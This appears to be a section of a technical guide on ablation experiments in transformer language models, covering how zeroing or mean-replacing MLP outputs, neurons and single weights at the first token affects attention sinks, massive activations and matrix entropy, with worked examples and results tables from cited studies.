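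No later block made up for the missing output, which is also a little surprising. Without a BOS token, sinks in Llama 3.1 8B become widespread one block later, which suggests that the MLP of block 1 can enlarge the vector of an ordinary first token. It evidently did not do this for the BOS token in the ablated Llama 3 8B, perhaps because it can only do so after the MLP of block 0 has changed the token's vector.

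The result supports the claim that, in Llama 3 8B with a BOS token, the MLP output of block 0 at the BOS position is necessary for the large BOS norm and for the sinks on that token in later blocks. One text is enough to test the effect on the norm, because the BOS token's vector is the same for every text, including in the ablated run. Testing the effect on the sinks requires many texts, since the other tokens' queries vary from text to text.

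This test can show only that the MLP output is necessary. It may not be sufficient, because the later heads also need queries that match the BOS token's key. The test compares the normal output only with zero, and replacing it with an average output or the output from another input could give a different result.

### Matrix entropy

Matrix entropy measures how evenly the token vectors of a text spread over different directions. Stack the $T$ vectors at one depth as the rows of a matrix $X$, and let $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge\sigma_r$ be its singular values. Each $\sigma_j^2$ is the total squared length of the vectors along one of $r$ perpendicular directions. The entropy is

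$$H(X) = -\sum_{j=1}^{r} p_j\log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}$$

The entropy is 0 if all the vectors lie along one line ($p_1=1$) and $\log r$ if they spread evenly over $r$ directions. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues try to explain why many models have low entropy in their middle layers, a pattern they call a compression valley.

They proved that one very long vector is enough to cause it. Let $M=\lVert x_0\rVert^2$ be the first token's squared length and $R$ the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths. The largest $\sigma_j^2$ is the greatest total squared length along any single direction, so it cannot be less than the total along the direction of $x_0$. The first token contributes all of $M$ to that total, and the others contribute some fraction $\alpha$ of $R$. This gives

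$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M+\alpha R, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_1 \ge \frac{M+\alpha R}{M+R}$$

In a 100-token text where the first vector has length 100 and the others have length 1, $M=10{,}000$ and $R=99$, so at least 99% of the total squared length lies along one direction even if $\alpha=0$. If the first vector instead has length 2, the bound falls to about 4%.

The entropy result therefore adds little to the norm result. Entropy is low in the ordinary run because the BOS token's vector is so long, and shortening the vector removes that cause. Measurements across the layers of six unmodified models fit this. Changes in the BOS norm from one layer to the next correlated with changes in entropy at −0.9 on average, compared with 0.58 for the sink rate one layer later. The fall in the sink rate is more informative because no theorem ties the sinks to the norm, as one does for entropy.

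Entropy is still useful for ruling out a replacement, because a giant vector lowers it at any position. Suppose another token had grown to 100 times the usual length in place of the BOS token. If $p$ is the lower bound on $p_1$, the same paper shows that

$$H(X) \le -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)+(1-p)\log(r-1)$$

With $p=0.99$ and $r=100$ this is about 0.14 bits. The measured 0.4 to 0.5 bits is well above that, so a single giant vector is unlikely to have formed elsewhere.

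The unit of the entropy is uncertain. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues give the ablation results in bits, but in another figure they call the measure "normalized entropy", which would make it a fraction of the maximum, $\log r$. The unit affects our estimate of how spread out the vectors were after the ablation. At 0.5 bits, at least 89% of the total squared length would still lie along one direction, whereas at half the maximum for $r=100$, the entropy would match an even spread over 10 directions. The argument against a replacement holds in both cases, because 0.14 bits is only about 0.02 of the maximum for $r=100$.

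By the same bound, if the BOS norm were 1,000 times that of the other tokens, the entropy of a 100-token text could be at most about 0.002 bits. The reported 0.02 bits fits a ratio closer to 100, at least for texts of about 100 tokens. For much longer texts the bound is higher, so a ratio of 1,000 would also be possible.

### A four-channel example

The effect of the ablation can be worked out by hand in an invented example with four channels and 20 tokens. Each token starts with the vector $(1,1,1,1)$. An early MLP adds $(99,0,0,0)$ to the first token and nothing to the others. In the next block, an attention head scores each token by taking the dot product of its normalised vector with the weights $(3,-1,-1,-1)$.

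With the MLP's output, the first token's vector is $(100,1,1,1)$. Its root mean square is

$$\sqrt{\frac{100^2+1+1+1}{4}} \approx 50.0$$

so the normalised vector is about $(2.00,\,0.02,\,0.02,\,0.02)$ and its score is $3(2.00)-3(0.02)\approx 5.94$. The other tokens' vectors are unchanged by normalisation and score $3-1-1-1=0$. For the last token, which can attend to all 20, the attention weight on the first is

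$$\frac{e^{5.94}}{e^{5.94}+19e^0} \approx 0.95$$

Without the MLP's output, the first token is like all the others and its attention weight is $1/20=0.05$. The ablation removes the sink and also reduces the first token's norm from 50 times that of the other tokens to the same as theirs. However, other changes to the MLP's output show that the head was not responding to the norm.

| MLP output | First token's vector | Norm | Score | Attention weight |
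|---|---|---|---|---|
| (99, 0, 0, 0) | (100, 1, 1, 1) | 100.0 | 5.94 | 0.95 |
| (9.9, 0, 0, 0) | (10.9, 1, 1, 1) | 11.0 | 5.38 | 0.92 |
| (0.99, 0, 0, 0) | (1.99, 1, 1, 1) | 2.6 | 2.25 | 0.33 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2.0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| (0, 99, 0, 0) | (1, 100, 1, 1) | 100.0 | −1.98 | 0.007 |

Making the MLP's output ten times smaller shrinks the norm by almost the same factor, but the attention weight falls only from 0.95 to 0.92. This is because RMSNorm keeps the vector's direction but discards its size, and $(10.9,1,1,1)$ still points almost entirely along the first channel. In the last row, the MLP adds a vector of the original length along the second channel instead. The norm is as large as it was originally, but the first token gets less attention than any other.

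In this example, length matters only because a larger addition turns the vector further towards the first channel.

### Models that build the vector in stages

In some models, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues had to zero the MLP's contribution in several blocks to eliminate the compression: blocks 3 and 4 of Qwen2 7B, and blocks 0, 5, 6 and 7 of Pythia 410M. Zeroing it in only one of these blocks reduced the compression partly. In 2026, Sun and colleagues found step-up MLPs in blocks 3 and 4 of the newer Qwen2.5 7B, so the two findings support each other.

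Peng and colleagues note that Qwen and Pythia models do not put a BOS token first by default, so the ablated token in these two models may not be one. Unless the experimenter adds a BOS token, the first token varies with the text, and even the norm result needs to be checked on more than one text.

The four-channel example shows why single-stage results are hard to interpret. Suppose two MLPs in consecutive blocks add 60 and then 39 to the first channel, for a total of 99. Removing the 60 leaves the vector $(40,1,1,1)$, whose norm is 60% smaller but whose attention weight is still 0.95. Removing only the 39 also leaves the weight at 0.95. Neither MLP seems necessary for the sink when tested alone, but removing both lowers the weight to 0.05.

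In a real model, the stages may also depend on each other. For example, block 3's MLP might turn the first token's vector towards the direction that block 4's MLP amplifies. Removing block 3's output would then also shrink block 4's output, so the effects of removing each separately would not add up to the effect of removing both.

With two stages there are only three possible ablations, and it is easy to run them all, but the four blocks in Pythia 410M allow 15. A reasonable selection is to remove each output alone, then all of them, then all but one. Removing all but one shows whether any single stage can produce the sink by itself.

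The finding about partial and complete removal in these models concerns compression, which follows the norm closely. But for the sinks, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues acknowledge exceptions that depend on the model, including cases where the sinks persisted after compression had disappeared, so the clean result in Llama 3 8B does not hold for every model. In those cases, the first token may have kept enough of its direction to attract attention without a large norm, or the sinks may never have depended on the removed MLP outputs.

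### Partial effects in Qwen3-4B and GPT-2

Ablation can also have a partial effect in a model whose norm seems to jump only once. Shi and colleagues removed the MLP in block 6 of Qwen3-4B, the block where massive activations normally appear. Large activations still emerged in the intermediate layers but gradually disappeared in deeper ones. They conclude that earlier components can briefly produce elevated activations, but that the MLP is needed to sustain them.

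The order of computation makes this explanation doubtful. Everything before the MLP of block 6 runs as usual in the ablated model, and in the ordinary model the first token's vector is not unusually large at that point. If the vector grows in the ablated run, a later sublayer must have added most of its length. The earlier blocks may still have given the vector a direction that this sublayer responds to. The result concerns only the norm, because the experiment compares hidden states and not attention weights.

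In GPT-2, skipping the MLPs weakened the attention sinks but did not eliminate them. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, skipped every MLP in the 124-million-parameter version. They used 300 texts of 40 tokens each, taken equally from film reviews, mathematics problems and computer code. With the MLPs in place, tokens in the second half of each text gave the first token an average attention of 0.563 across all heads in blocks 3 to 10 (layers 4 to 11 in the paper's numbering). Without the MLPs, the average was 0.283.

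Zeroing all 12 MLPs therefore left about half of the attention to the first token. The remaining 0.283 is still far above the average of about 0.034 that the first token would receive from those positions if attention were spread evenly. This may be because GPT-2, unlike Llama, adds a learned vector for each position to the token embeddings, so the first token is already distinguishable before any sublayer runs.

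This ablation doesn't isolate the effect of the first block. Ran-Milo and colleagues attribute the drop from 0.563 to 0.283 mainly to the MLP of block 0, which turns the first position's vector into one with massive activations. But they also skipped the other MLPs, because they had observed that these process the position vectors in a similar but weaker way. The drop therefore combines the effects of 12 MLPs. It also includes changes to the queries of all the later tokens, since those tokens lost their MLP outputs too. Zeroing the MLP output of block 0 at only the first token would show how much of the drop comes from that one output.

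## Choosing what to put in place of the removed output

All the ablations so far set an output to zero, either directly or by skipping the sublayer. Much of the literature on model components advises against using zero, but for the first token, the usual alternatives can put back almost exactly what the experimenter meant to remove.

### Five replacement values

Suppose the ablation covers one MLP output at the first token, and let $r$ be the vector that takes its place:

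$$x_0^{(\ell+1)} = x_0^{(\ell)} + a_0^{(\ell)} + r$$

Here $m_0(x)$ is the normal output on text $x$, and $x'$ is another text drawn at random from the same collection. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) lists four common choices of $r$. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) added optimal ablation.

| Method | Replacement $r$ | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | Whether the effect needs this output at all |
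| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{x'}[m_0(x')]$ | Whether it needs the output to vary between texts |
| Resample | $m_0(x')$ | Whether it needs the output from this particular text |
| Noise | $m_0(x+\varepsilon)$, with $\varepsilon$ random | Whether it needs an output computed from an accurate input |
| Optimal | $a^*=\arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_x\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(x)\,\Vert\,M(x;a)\big)$ | How well the model can predict with the best fixed output |

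In the last row, $M(x)$ is the model's normal prediction of the next token and $M(x;a)$ is its prediction with the output fixed at $a$. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is 0 only when they match. $a^*$ has no direct formula, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

Mean and resample ablation can give different results. Suppose the first full stop in a text has an output 1,000 times the ordinary size, and it falls at position 9 in one text out of 20. The mean for position 9 is then about 50 times the ordinary size, and mean ablation inserts it into every text. The model never produces an output of that size there, so a mean can be as unnatural as zero. Resampling avoids this by inserting the full-size output in about one run out of 20 and an ordinary output in the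 others, but it needs more runs. McGrath and colleagues took replacements from 15 other prompts and found that the effect varied substantially from one to another.

In the noise formula, $\varepsilon$ disturbs the token embeddings. The causal mask keeps noise on later tokens from reaching $m_0$, so only noise on the first token's embedding can affect it. Even that noise may have little effect in GPT-2. When Ran-Milo and colleagues zeroed the BOS token's embedding and kept only its position vector, average attention to the first token was 0.561, compared with 0.563 normally.

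### The case against zero

There is no reason to expect a network to treat a zero output as absent unless it was trained to do so. McGrath and colleagues note that zero typically lies outside the range of inputs later layers received in training, except in models whose training randomly switched off whole layers. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* favors the mean for the same reason, describing it as less likely to produce unusual activations. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), which aimed to cut a model down to the components needed for one task, zero ablation was so aggressive that the reduced model had to keep more components.

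Li and Janson separate two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information about the text. Spoofing is the misleading information that the replacement adds, either by making the text look like a different one or by contradicting what other components still carry. They illustrate this with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information is removed, a sensible classifier gives each answer a probability of one half, and its loss is $\log 2\approx 0.69$. If the component receives its value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong answer a probability of one, and its loss is infinite.

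To measure how much spoofing matters, they ablated the 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, one at a time. Each prompt names two people and then repeats one of the names, and the model has to supply the other. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's normal prediction, averaged over components. The last column gives the rank correlation between each method's ordering of the components and that of a more careful method, which swaps in outputs from a matched prompt with different names.

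| Method | Average loss | Optimal ablation's loss as a share of this method's (median component) | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

Optimal ablation can't do worse than the other three methods. Each of them inserts a value that doesn't depend on the text, so its expected loss is an average of the losses from fixed values, and the best fixed value does at least as well as that average. The optimal value also carries no information about the text, so Li and Janson attribute the whole difference in loss to spoofing. By their account, about 89% of the damage from zeroing the median component comes from the choice of zero.

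This is strong evidence against zeroing as a general measure of importance, but it doesn't cover the first token. Li and Janson replaced outputs only from position 1 onwards when they used zero and optimal ablation. Their prompts all begin with the same padding token, so the output at position 0 never varies, and they regard it as a structural part of the architecture. Zeroing also has a problem that the other methods share in a less extreme form. Li and Janson point out that nearly any replacement takes a network outside its normal range, because the remaining components still reflect the original text.

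### Why the first token reverses the advice

The first token's output can be split into its mean over texts and whatever is left:

$$m_0(x) = \mu + \delta(x), \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}_{x'}[m_0(x')]$$

Zero ablation removes both the mean and $\delta(x)$. Mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$, and resampling replaces it with $\delta(x')$. If $\delta$ is small, neither mean ablation nor resampling changes the output much.

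With a BOS token, the output never varies, so $\delta(x)$ is exactly 0. The mean and any resampled value both equal the normal output, so mean or resample ablation doesn't change the run, and every sink remains. The optimal value can also be the normal output, since this gives the minimum possible divergence of 0. An experimenter who followed the usual advice in Llama 3 8B might conclude that the MLP of block 0 has nothing to do with the sinks, although Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues eliminated them by zeroing the same output.

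The conflict comes from different definitions of "removing" a component. Li and Janson count an ablation as total if the replacement is independent of the text. The BOS token's normal output already meets this condition, so by their measure it has no importance, and all the damage from zeroing it counts as spoofing. That is reasonable if the aim is to find where a model stores information about its input. But later heads may depend on a constant vector, and a method that preserves constants can't detect that dependence.

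Without a BOS token, the first word varies and $\delta(x)$ is no longer 0. How much this matters depends on the spread of the large entries. Sun and colleagues measured that spread in 2024 over 100 texts of 4,096 tokens each.

| Model | Entry | Mean ± standard deviation | Spread relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Largest | 2,556.8 ± 141.0 | 5.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | Second largest | −1,507.0 ± 83.0 | 5.5% |
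| Llama 2 7B | Median magnitude | 0.2 ± 0.3 | 150% |
| Llama 2 13B | Largest | −1,277.5 ± 14.6 | 1.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | Second largest | −787.8 ± 8.0 | 1.0% |

In each model, the two large entries vary by almost the same percentage, as expected if the vector changes in length but keeps its direction. RMSNorm discards the length, so replacing the output with its mean should make little difference to the keys that later heads compute.

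The smaller channels vary much more, but they hardly affect the vector's direction. If each of the 4,096 channels in Llama 2 7B varied by about 0.5, the varying part would have a norm of about $0.5\times\sqrt{4096}=32$. The two large entries alone have a norm of about 2,970, so the varying part would turn the vector by roughly 0.6 degrees.

The exceptions are texts that begin with one of the few tokens that don't develop massive activations. In those texts, mean ablation would add a large vector that the model doesn't normally produce, and might create an attention sink.

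Mean and resample ablation test whether the sinks depend on the input, while zeroing tests whether they need the output to be there at all. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) calls zero ablation "a clear test of necessity" for attention heads, and the claim being tested here is that the output is necessary for the sinks.

### Setting massive activations to zero or to their mean

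Sun and colleagues zeroed the massive activations and, separately, set the same entries to their means over 100 texts from RedPajama, a public collection of training text. They measured perplexity and average accuracy on five sets of questions about reading, common sense and science.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary run | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.95% | 36.75% | 68.94% |
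| Llama 2 13B | 71.94% | 37.50% | 71.92% |

Three of the five sets offer two answers and the other two usually offer four, so guessing would score about 40%. Zeroing as few as two to four numbers left the models no better than chance, but fixing the same numbers at their means lowered their scores by at most 0.02 percentage points. Sun and colleagues concluded that massive activations work as fixed biases, which are constants that the model adds regardless of the input.

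Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in vision models, including in one experiment that replaced whole vectors. Some versions of the image model DINOv2 have "registers", extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the picture. They replaced every register's vector at every layer with its mean over 10,000 images. Accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 percentage points in any of the four model sizes. This experiment is closer to replacing a block's whole output than one that changes a few entries, but the replacement went into the stream and the models were not language models.

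*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the language-model experiment on a much wider range of models. It ran models both with and without a BOS token, whereas the original experiments had none by default. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text for some of the models. The rows without a BOS token come from Sun and colleagues, and the rest from Owen and colleagues.

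| Model | BOS token | Ordinary run | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | No | 5.47 | infinite | 5.47 |
| Llama 2 13B | No | 4.88 | 5,729 | 4.88 |
| Llama 2 7B | Yes | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Yes | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Mistral 7B | Yes | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Falcon 7B | Yes | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Yes | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 14B | Yes | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

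The runs without a BOS token are better evidence than the last column that the values of the massive activations barely depend on the input. With a BOS token, the massive activations at position 0 are the same in every text, so setting them to their mean doesn't change them. Only massive activations on later tokens could have affected the result.

The results for zero are more informative because they differ so much between models. Zeroing did little harm in Gemma 2 9B and Phi-4. If zero broke models merely because it is an unusual value, we would expect it to seriously damage all of them. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models zeroing would damage. Abrupt growth in the early layers tended to accompany more damage, but there were exceptions.

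These perplexity figures can't substitute for a sink rate. The experiments also changed entries of the residual stream directly, whereas an MLP ablation changes what one sublayer adds to the stream.

### Which positions and texts to average over

The position-0 mean is an average over texts at one position. An experimenter could instead average over every position in every text, which is easy to do by accident, since one line of code can average over both. Suppose the first token's output is 1,000 times the ordinary size and each text has 64 tokens. The first token alone then contributes

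$$\frac{1000}{64}\approx 15.6$$

to the mean, so the replacement is still about 16 times the ordinary size and points in nearly the same direction as the original. This is a calculation and not a reported finding. It also means that the outcome depends on the length of the texts. With 4,096 tokens, the first token's contribution would fall to about a quarter of the ordinary size.

In the four-channel example from the previous section, the MLP adds $(99,0,0,0)$ to the first of 20 tokens and nothing to the others, so its mean output over all positions is $(4.95,0,0,0)$.

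| Replacement | Tokens that receive it | First token's vector | Attention weight on the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | First | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.05 |
| Mean at position 0 | First | (100, 1, 1, 1) | 0.95 |
| Mean over all positions | First | (5.95, 1, 1, 1) | 0.86 |
| Mean over all positions | All 20 | (5.95, 1, 1, 1) | 0.05 |

The sink survives almost intact when the overall mean is inserted at the first token only, even though the mean is 20 times smaller than the original output. Inserting the same vector at every token removes the sink, because all 20 tokens then attract attention equally. This looks exactly like the result for zero, although the direction that attracts attention is now present at every token. An experimenter who reported only "mean ablation" could therefore have found either outcome.

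The texts used to compute the mean should also match the test texts in whether they include a BOS token. Owen and colleagues found massive activations in Gemma 7B with a BOS token but none without one. If the mean came from texts without a BOS token and was inserted into a run with one, the large output would probably disappear, and mean ablation would behave much like zeroing. The BOS token can also change where massive activations occur. *House of Cards* (2024) gives an example from Mistral 7B in which they are on the first full stop when there is no BOS token, and on the BOS token when there is one.

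Tokens of different kinds need separate means for the same reason. Owen and colleagues kept one set of means for massive activations at position 0 and another for those at later positions, because the two differ so much in scale.

### A rule for choosing

Zero is a suitable main replacement for testing whether the sinks need a block's output at the first token, with results for a second value reported beside it. The choice of second value depends on whether the model receives a BOS token.

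Without a BOS token, use the position-0 mean, computed over many texts with different opening words. The four possible outcomes have different readings:

| With zero | With the position-0 mean | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sinks disappear | Sinks remain | The sinks need the output but not its variation between texts |
| Sinks disappear | Sinks disappear | The sinks need something that varies between texts, or the averaging set is wrong |
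| Sinks remain | Sinks remain | The sinks don't need this output, at least while the other blocks are intact |
| Sinks remain | Sinks disappear | The mean itself disrupts the sinks, so the averaging set needs checking |

With a BOS token, substituting the position-0 mean must reproduce the ordinary run, apart from rounding, so it is a useful check on the code but not a second experiment. A better choice is the same MLP's mean output over ordinary tokens at later positions, leaving out any with massive activations. This gives the first token the kind of output that the MLP normally gives other tokens, which partly answers the objection that zero is unnatural. If the sinks disappear with both zero and this mean, the result doesn't depend on a peculiarity of zero. If they disappear only with zero, the claim that the sinks need the large output is in doubt. Neither value shows whether an unrelated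 change of the same size would have the same effect, so a size-matched null is needed to test that.

The report should include the sink rate and norm ratio for both zero and mean replacement, the positions where the output was replaced, and the texts and positions used to compute the mean.

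## Narrowing the cause to a sublayer, a neuron or a weight

If zeroing a block's output at the first token makes the sinks disappear, the cause could still be almost anywhere in that block, which has about 200 million weights in Llama 2 7B. Removing smaller parts of the block can narrow the cause to one sublayer or attention head, then to one neuron, and in some models to a single weight.

### Sublayers and attention heads

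The first step is to zero the MLP output and the attention output in separate runs. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues eliminated the sinks in Llama 3 8B by removing only the MLP output. The attention sublayer may still matter, because its output can help turn the MLP's input towards the direction that the MLP amplifies.

If each removal weakens the sinks, one can compare the norm of the MLP output with and without the attention output. A large drop means that at least part of the attention sublayer's effect passes through the MLP.

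The attention output is itself a sum, with one term for each head:

$$a_t = \sum_h W_O^{(h)} o_t^{(h)}$$

Here $o_t^{(h)}$ is head $h$'s weighted average of value vectors, and $W_O^{(h)}$ maps it into the residual stream. An experimenter can therefore subtract one head's term exactly and leave the others unchanged.

Peng and colleagues used this method in the experiment described earlier. When they subtracted head 29 of block 0 in Llama 3.1 8B, the first tokens' cluster appeared a block sooner, in the up-projection of block 0's MLP. They used 1,024 texts of at most 64 tokens, without a BOS token. The first tokens were already different from the others, but the head's output had obscured the difference.

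Unusually, this ablation exposed a pattern instead of destroying one. It is evidence that block 0 contains information about position, but not that block 0's MLP uses it, because in an ordinary run the MLP also receives head 29's output. Subtracting that output removes it exactly from the residual stream, but RMSNorm then rescales the whole vector, so the other heads' contributions to the MLP's input also change in size.

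The evidence consists of two-dimensional plots, which can't show whether head 29 affects the sinks. To test that, one could subtract the output of each of the block's 32 heads in turn, at the first token only, and record the sink rate in later blocks.

### The RMSNorm before the MLP

Removing an MLP does not test the RMSNorm in front of it. Shi and colleagues removed each separately in block 6 of Qwen3-4B. Without the MLP, large activations still appeared in the middle blocks but then faded, as described earlier. Without the RMSNorm, the massive activation lasted through the network but was much smaller. They conclude that the MLP is the main cause of the massive activation and that the RMSNorm regulates its size, probably by amplifying particular channels. They compare the hidden states only in plots and don't report how much smaller the activation became.

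The test does not justify the explanation in terms of particular channels, because removing RMSNorm removes both the learned gains and the division by the root mean square, so the MLP receives the raw vector $x$. The step-up MLP's output is roughly quadratic in its input. If $x$ had a root mean square of 0.2, skipping the division alone would make the input 5 times smaller and the output about 25 times smaller, whatever the gains were. If the root mean square were 5, the output would be about 25 times larger.

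Shi and colleagues have separate evidence about the gains. They calculated what fraction of a token's squared output lay in the channels with the largest gains in each RMSNorm. In block 6, this fraction was much higher for the first token than for the others. They observed this in the unmodified model, but it suggests a cleaner removal experiment, which would keep the division and set every gain to the same average value. If the massive activation then shrinks, the pattern of gains is responsible.

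### Hidden neurons

With $h$ as its rescaled input, the output of a SwiGLU MLP is a sum over hidden neurons:

$$m = \sum_i z_i\,d_i, \qquad z_i = \mathrm{SiLU}\left(w_i^{\text{gate}}\cdot h\right)\left(w_i^{\text{up}}\cdot h\right)$$

The number $z_i$ is the neuron's activation. The neuron adds $z_i d_i$, where the fixed vector $d_i$ is column $i$ of $W_{\text{down}}$. Setting $w_i^{\text{gate}}$ or $w_i^{\text{up}}$ to zero makes $z_i$ zero for every input, which deletes the neuron.

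*House of Cards* traced massive activations back to these hidden values, a few of which are already huge before the down-projection. The paper ranks the neurons by $|z_i|$ on the BOS token and calls the gate and up rows of the top few "massive weights". In Llama 3 8B, the rows of the top five contain $2\times5\times4096=40{,}960$ weights, about 0.0005% of the model. The researchers zeroed these rows in one experiment, and in the other they kept them and zeroed all the other gate and up rows in the same MLP.

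| Model | Average over test sets | Ordinary run | Top five zeroed | Only top five kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Perplexity | 8.22 | 122.74 | 20.95 |
| Llama 3 8B | Accuracy | 73.0% | 39.4% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | Perplexity | 5.43 | 7,707 | 6.89 |
| Llama 3 70B | Accuracy | 80.1% | 38.9% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (8-bit) | Perplexity | 3.61 | 1,135 | 5.81 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (8-bit) | Accuracy | 81.3% | 38.1% | 76.4% |

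Guessing would score about 40% on these questions, so deleting five neurons left all three models at chance. Deleting thousands of others did far less damage. In Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters, keeping only one neuron in this MLP was nearly enough for ordinary accuracy, while the models with 70 billion or more needed about 30. These tests show only that a few of the MLP's neurons are nearly enough when the rest of the model is intact.

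The result doesn't carry over to every model family. Zeroing five neurons broke Mistral 7B, but Gemma 2 was almost unaffected even when the researchers zeroed all the gate and up weights in the chosen MLP. Gemma 2 applies an extra normalisation to each sublayer's output, and the researchers observed no attention sinks in it.

To connect these neurons to the sinks, an experimenter would have to repeat the removal and record the sink rate $R$. The effect of the neurons can then be compared with that of the whole MLP:

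$$\text{share of the drop} = \frac{R_{\text{ordinary}}-R_{\text{without neurons}}}{R_{\text{ordinary}}-R_{\text{without MLP}}}$$

If removing the MLP lowers the sink rate from 0.95 to 0 and removing five neurons lowers it to 0.10, removing the neurons reproduces about 89% of the drop. The shares for individual neurons may not add up to 100%, because RMSNorm and the softmax act on their combined output.

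*House of Cards* places these neurons in layer 2 of Llama 3 8B, which is block 1 because the paper counts layers from 1. However, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues eliminated the large BOS norm in the same model by zeroing the MLP of block 0. Unless one of the layer numbers is wrong, the most likely explanation is that block 0's MLP turns the BOS vector towards the direction that block 1's neurons amplify. The large norm would then require both MLPs, although block 1 supplies most of it.

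The sinks probably start before those neurons run, since nearly all heads in block 1 of the closely related Llama 3.1 8B already have a BOS sink. Removing the neurons can therefore test only the sinks from block 2 onwards.

*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines neuron 7890 in the MLP of block 1 of Llama 2 7B in detail. Its gate and up weights are exceptionally large, and the paper calls such neurons "super neurons". The first token's vector aligns closely with the neuron's gate weights and produces a very large value through its up weights. Later tokens barely activate it. Most entries of the neuron's output vector $d_{7890}$ are close to zero, but a few are large, including the one for channel 2533. After the RMSNorm at the start of block 2, the first token's value in that channel is 1.26, while the average magnitude across channels is 0.0048.

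These measurements connect the neuron to the input of the next attention sublayer, but they come from the unmodified model. Li and colleagues created new sinks by intervening in the attention sublayer, so testing whether the neuron is necessary still requires removing it.

That test should be limited to the first token. Zeroing a neuron's weights removes it at every position, including full stops and line breaks that have massive activations. The hidden values are the input to the down-projection, so a hook that runs just before that module can set $z_{7890}$ to zero at position 0 and leave it unchanged at other positions. A neuron found this way may not explain large norms at later positions. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang et al., 2025) reports that initial and later tokens reach high norms through different computations.

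### Single weights

The smallest possible removal is one entry of $W_{\text{down}}$. Channel $k$ of the MLP output is

$$m_k = \sum_i W_{\text{down}}^{(k,i)}\,z_i$$

so zeroing $W_{\text{down}}^{(k,i)}$ cuts the path from neuron $i$ to channel $k$ and leaves the neuron's other outputs in place. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that removing one such number can raise perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reduce accuracy to guessing. They call it a super weight and link it to unusually large activations.

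*Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) reports that the super weight in Llama 2 7B is at row 2533 and column 7890 of an early down-projection matrix. Those coordinates match the path from Li and colleagues' super neuron to its massive channel, so research on damage and research on the origin of sinks identified the same connection.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the removal with Yu and colleagues' coordinates in OLMo 1B and 7B, Phi-3-mini, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in all five. In OLMo 7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on a set of four-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. Evidently, a model can lose the ability to predict ordinary text and still rank four fixed answers fairly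 well. In OLMo 1B, however, accuracy on the same questions fell from about 61% to 27%, close to guessing.

In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues chose weights by size alone, and removing those weights had no measurable effect. This is probably because a weight contributes $W_{\text{down}}^{(k,i)}z_i$ to $m_k$, so even a very large weight contributes almost nothing if its neuron is inactive. The better candidate is the weight with the largest product $W_{\text{down}}^{(k,i)}z_i$ at the first token, and one ordinary run is enough to find it.

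A super weight may also be outside the block under test. Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 passages through OLMo 1B and found nine weight positions that produced the largest activation spikes every time. These positions were spread over layers 1 to 12 of the model's 16.

Removing a single weight can leave much of the large norm in place. If one weight supplied all of the larger massive entry in Llama 2 7B, removing it would cut the first token's norm only by about half, to roughly 1,510, still dozens of times that of an ordinary token. But the vector would turn by about 60 degrees, so later attention heads would receive a very different input. Someone who recorded only the norm might conclude that little had changed.

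Single removals are also unreliable when several channels share a role. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares the effect of removing the largest channel from two models on a small set of mathematics problems. LLaDA-8B, which generates text by gradually filling in masked tokens, has one dominant channel and produced only repetitive loops without it. Llama 3.1 8B has several channels of similar size, and its accuracy fell only slightly, but the large channels may still matter as a group. An experimenter who finds no effect from removing one weight or channel should also remove the next largest, and continue until the whole group is gone.

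### Why a smaller part may explain less

Even if zeroing the super weight in Llama 2 7B eliminated the sinks, the weight would be only one link in the chain that produces them. It has no effect unless neuron 7890 is active, and that neuron activates only because earlier computation has turned the first token's vector towards the neuron's gate weights. Later heads must then have key weights that respond to channel 2533 and queries that match the resulting key. Breaking the chain at any of these points could eliminate the sinks.

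Pulling one fuse in the house with the boiler would leave the rooms as cold as removing the boiler. The fuse is much easier to point to, but it explains less about how the rooms get warm.

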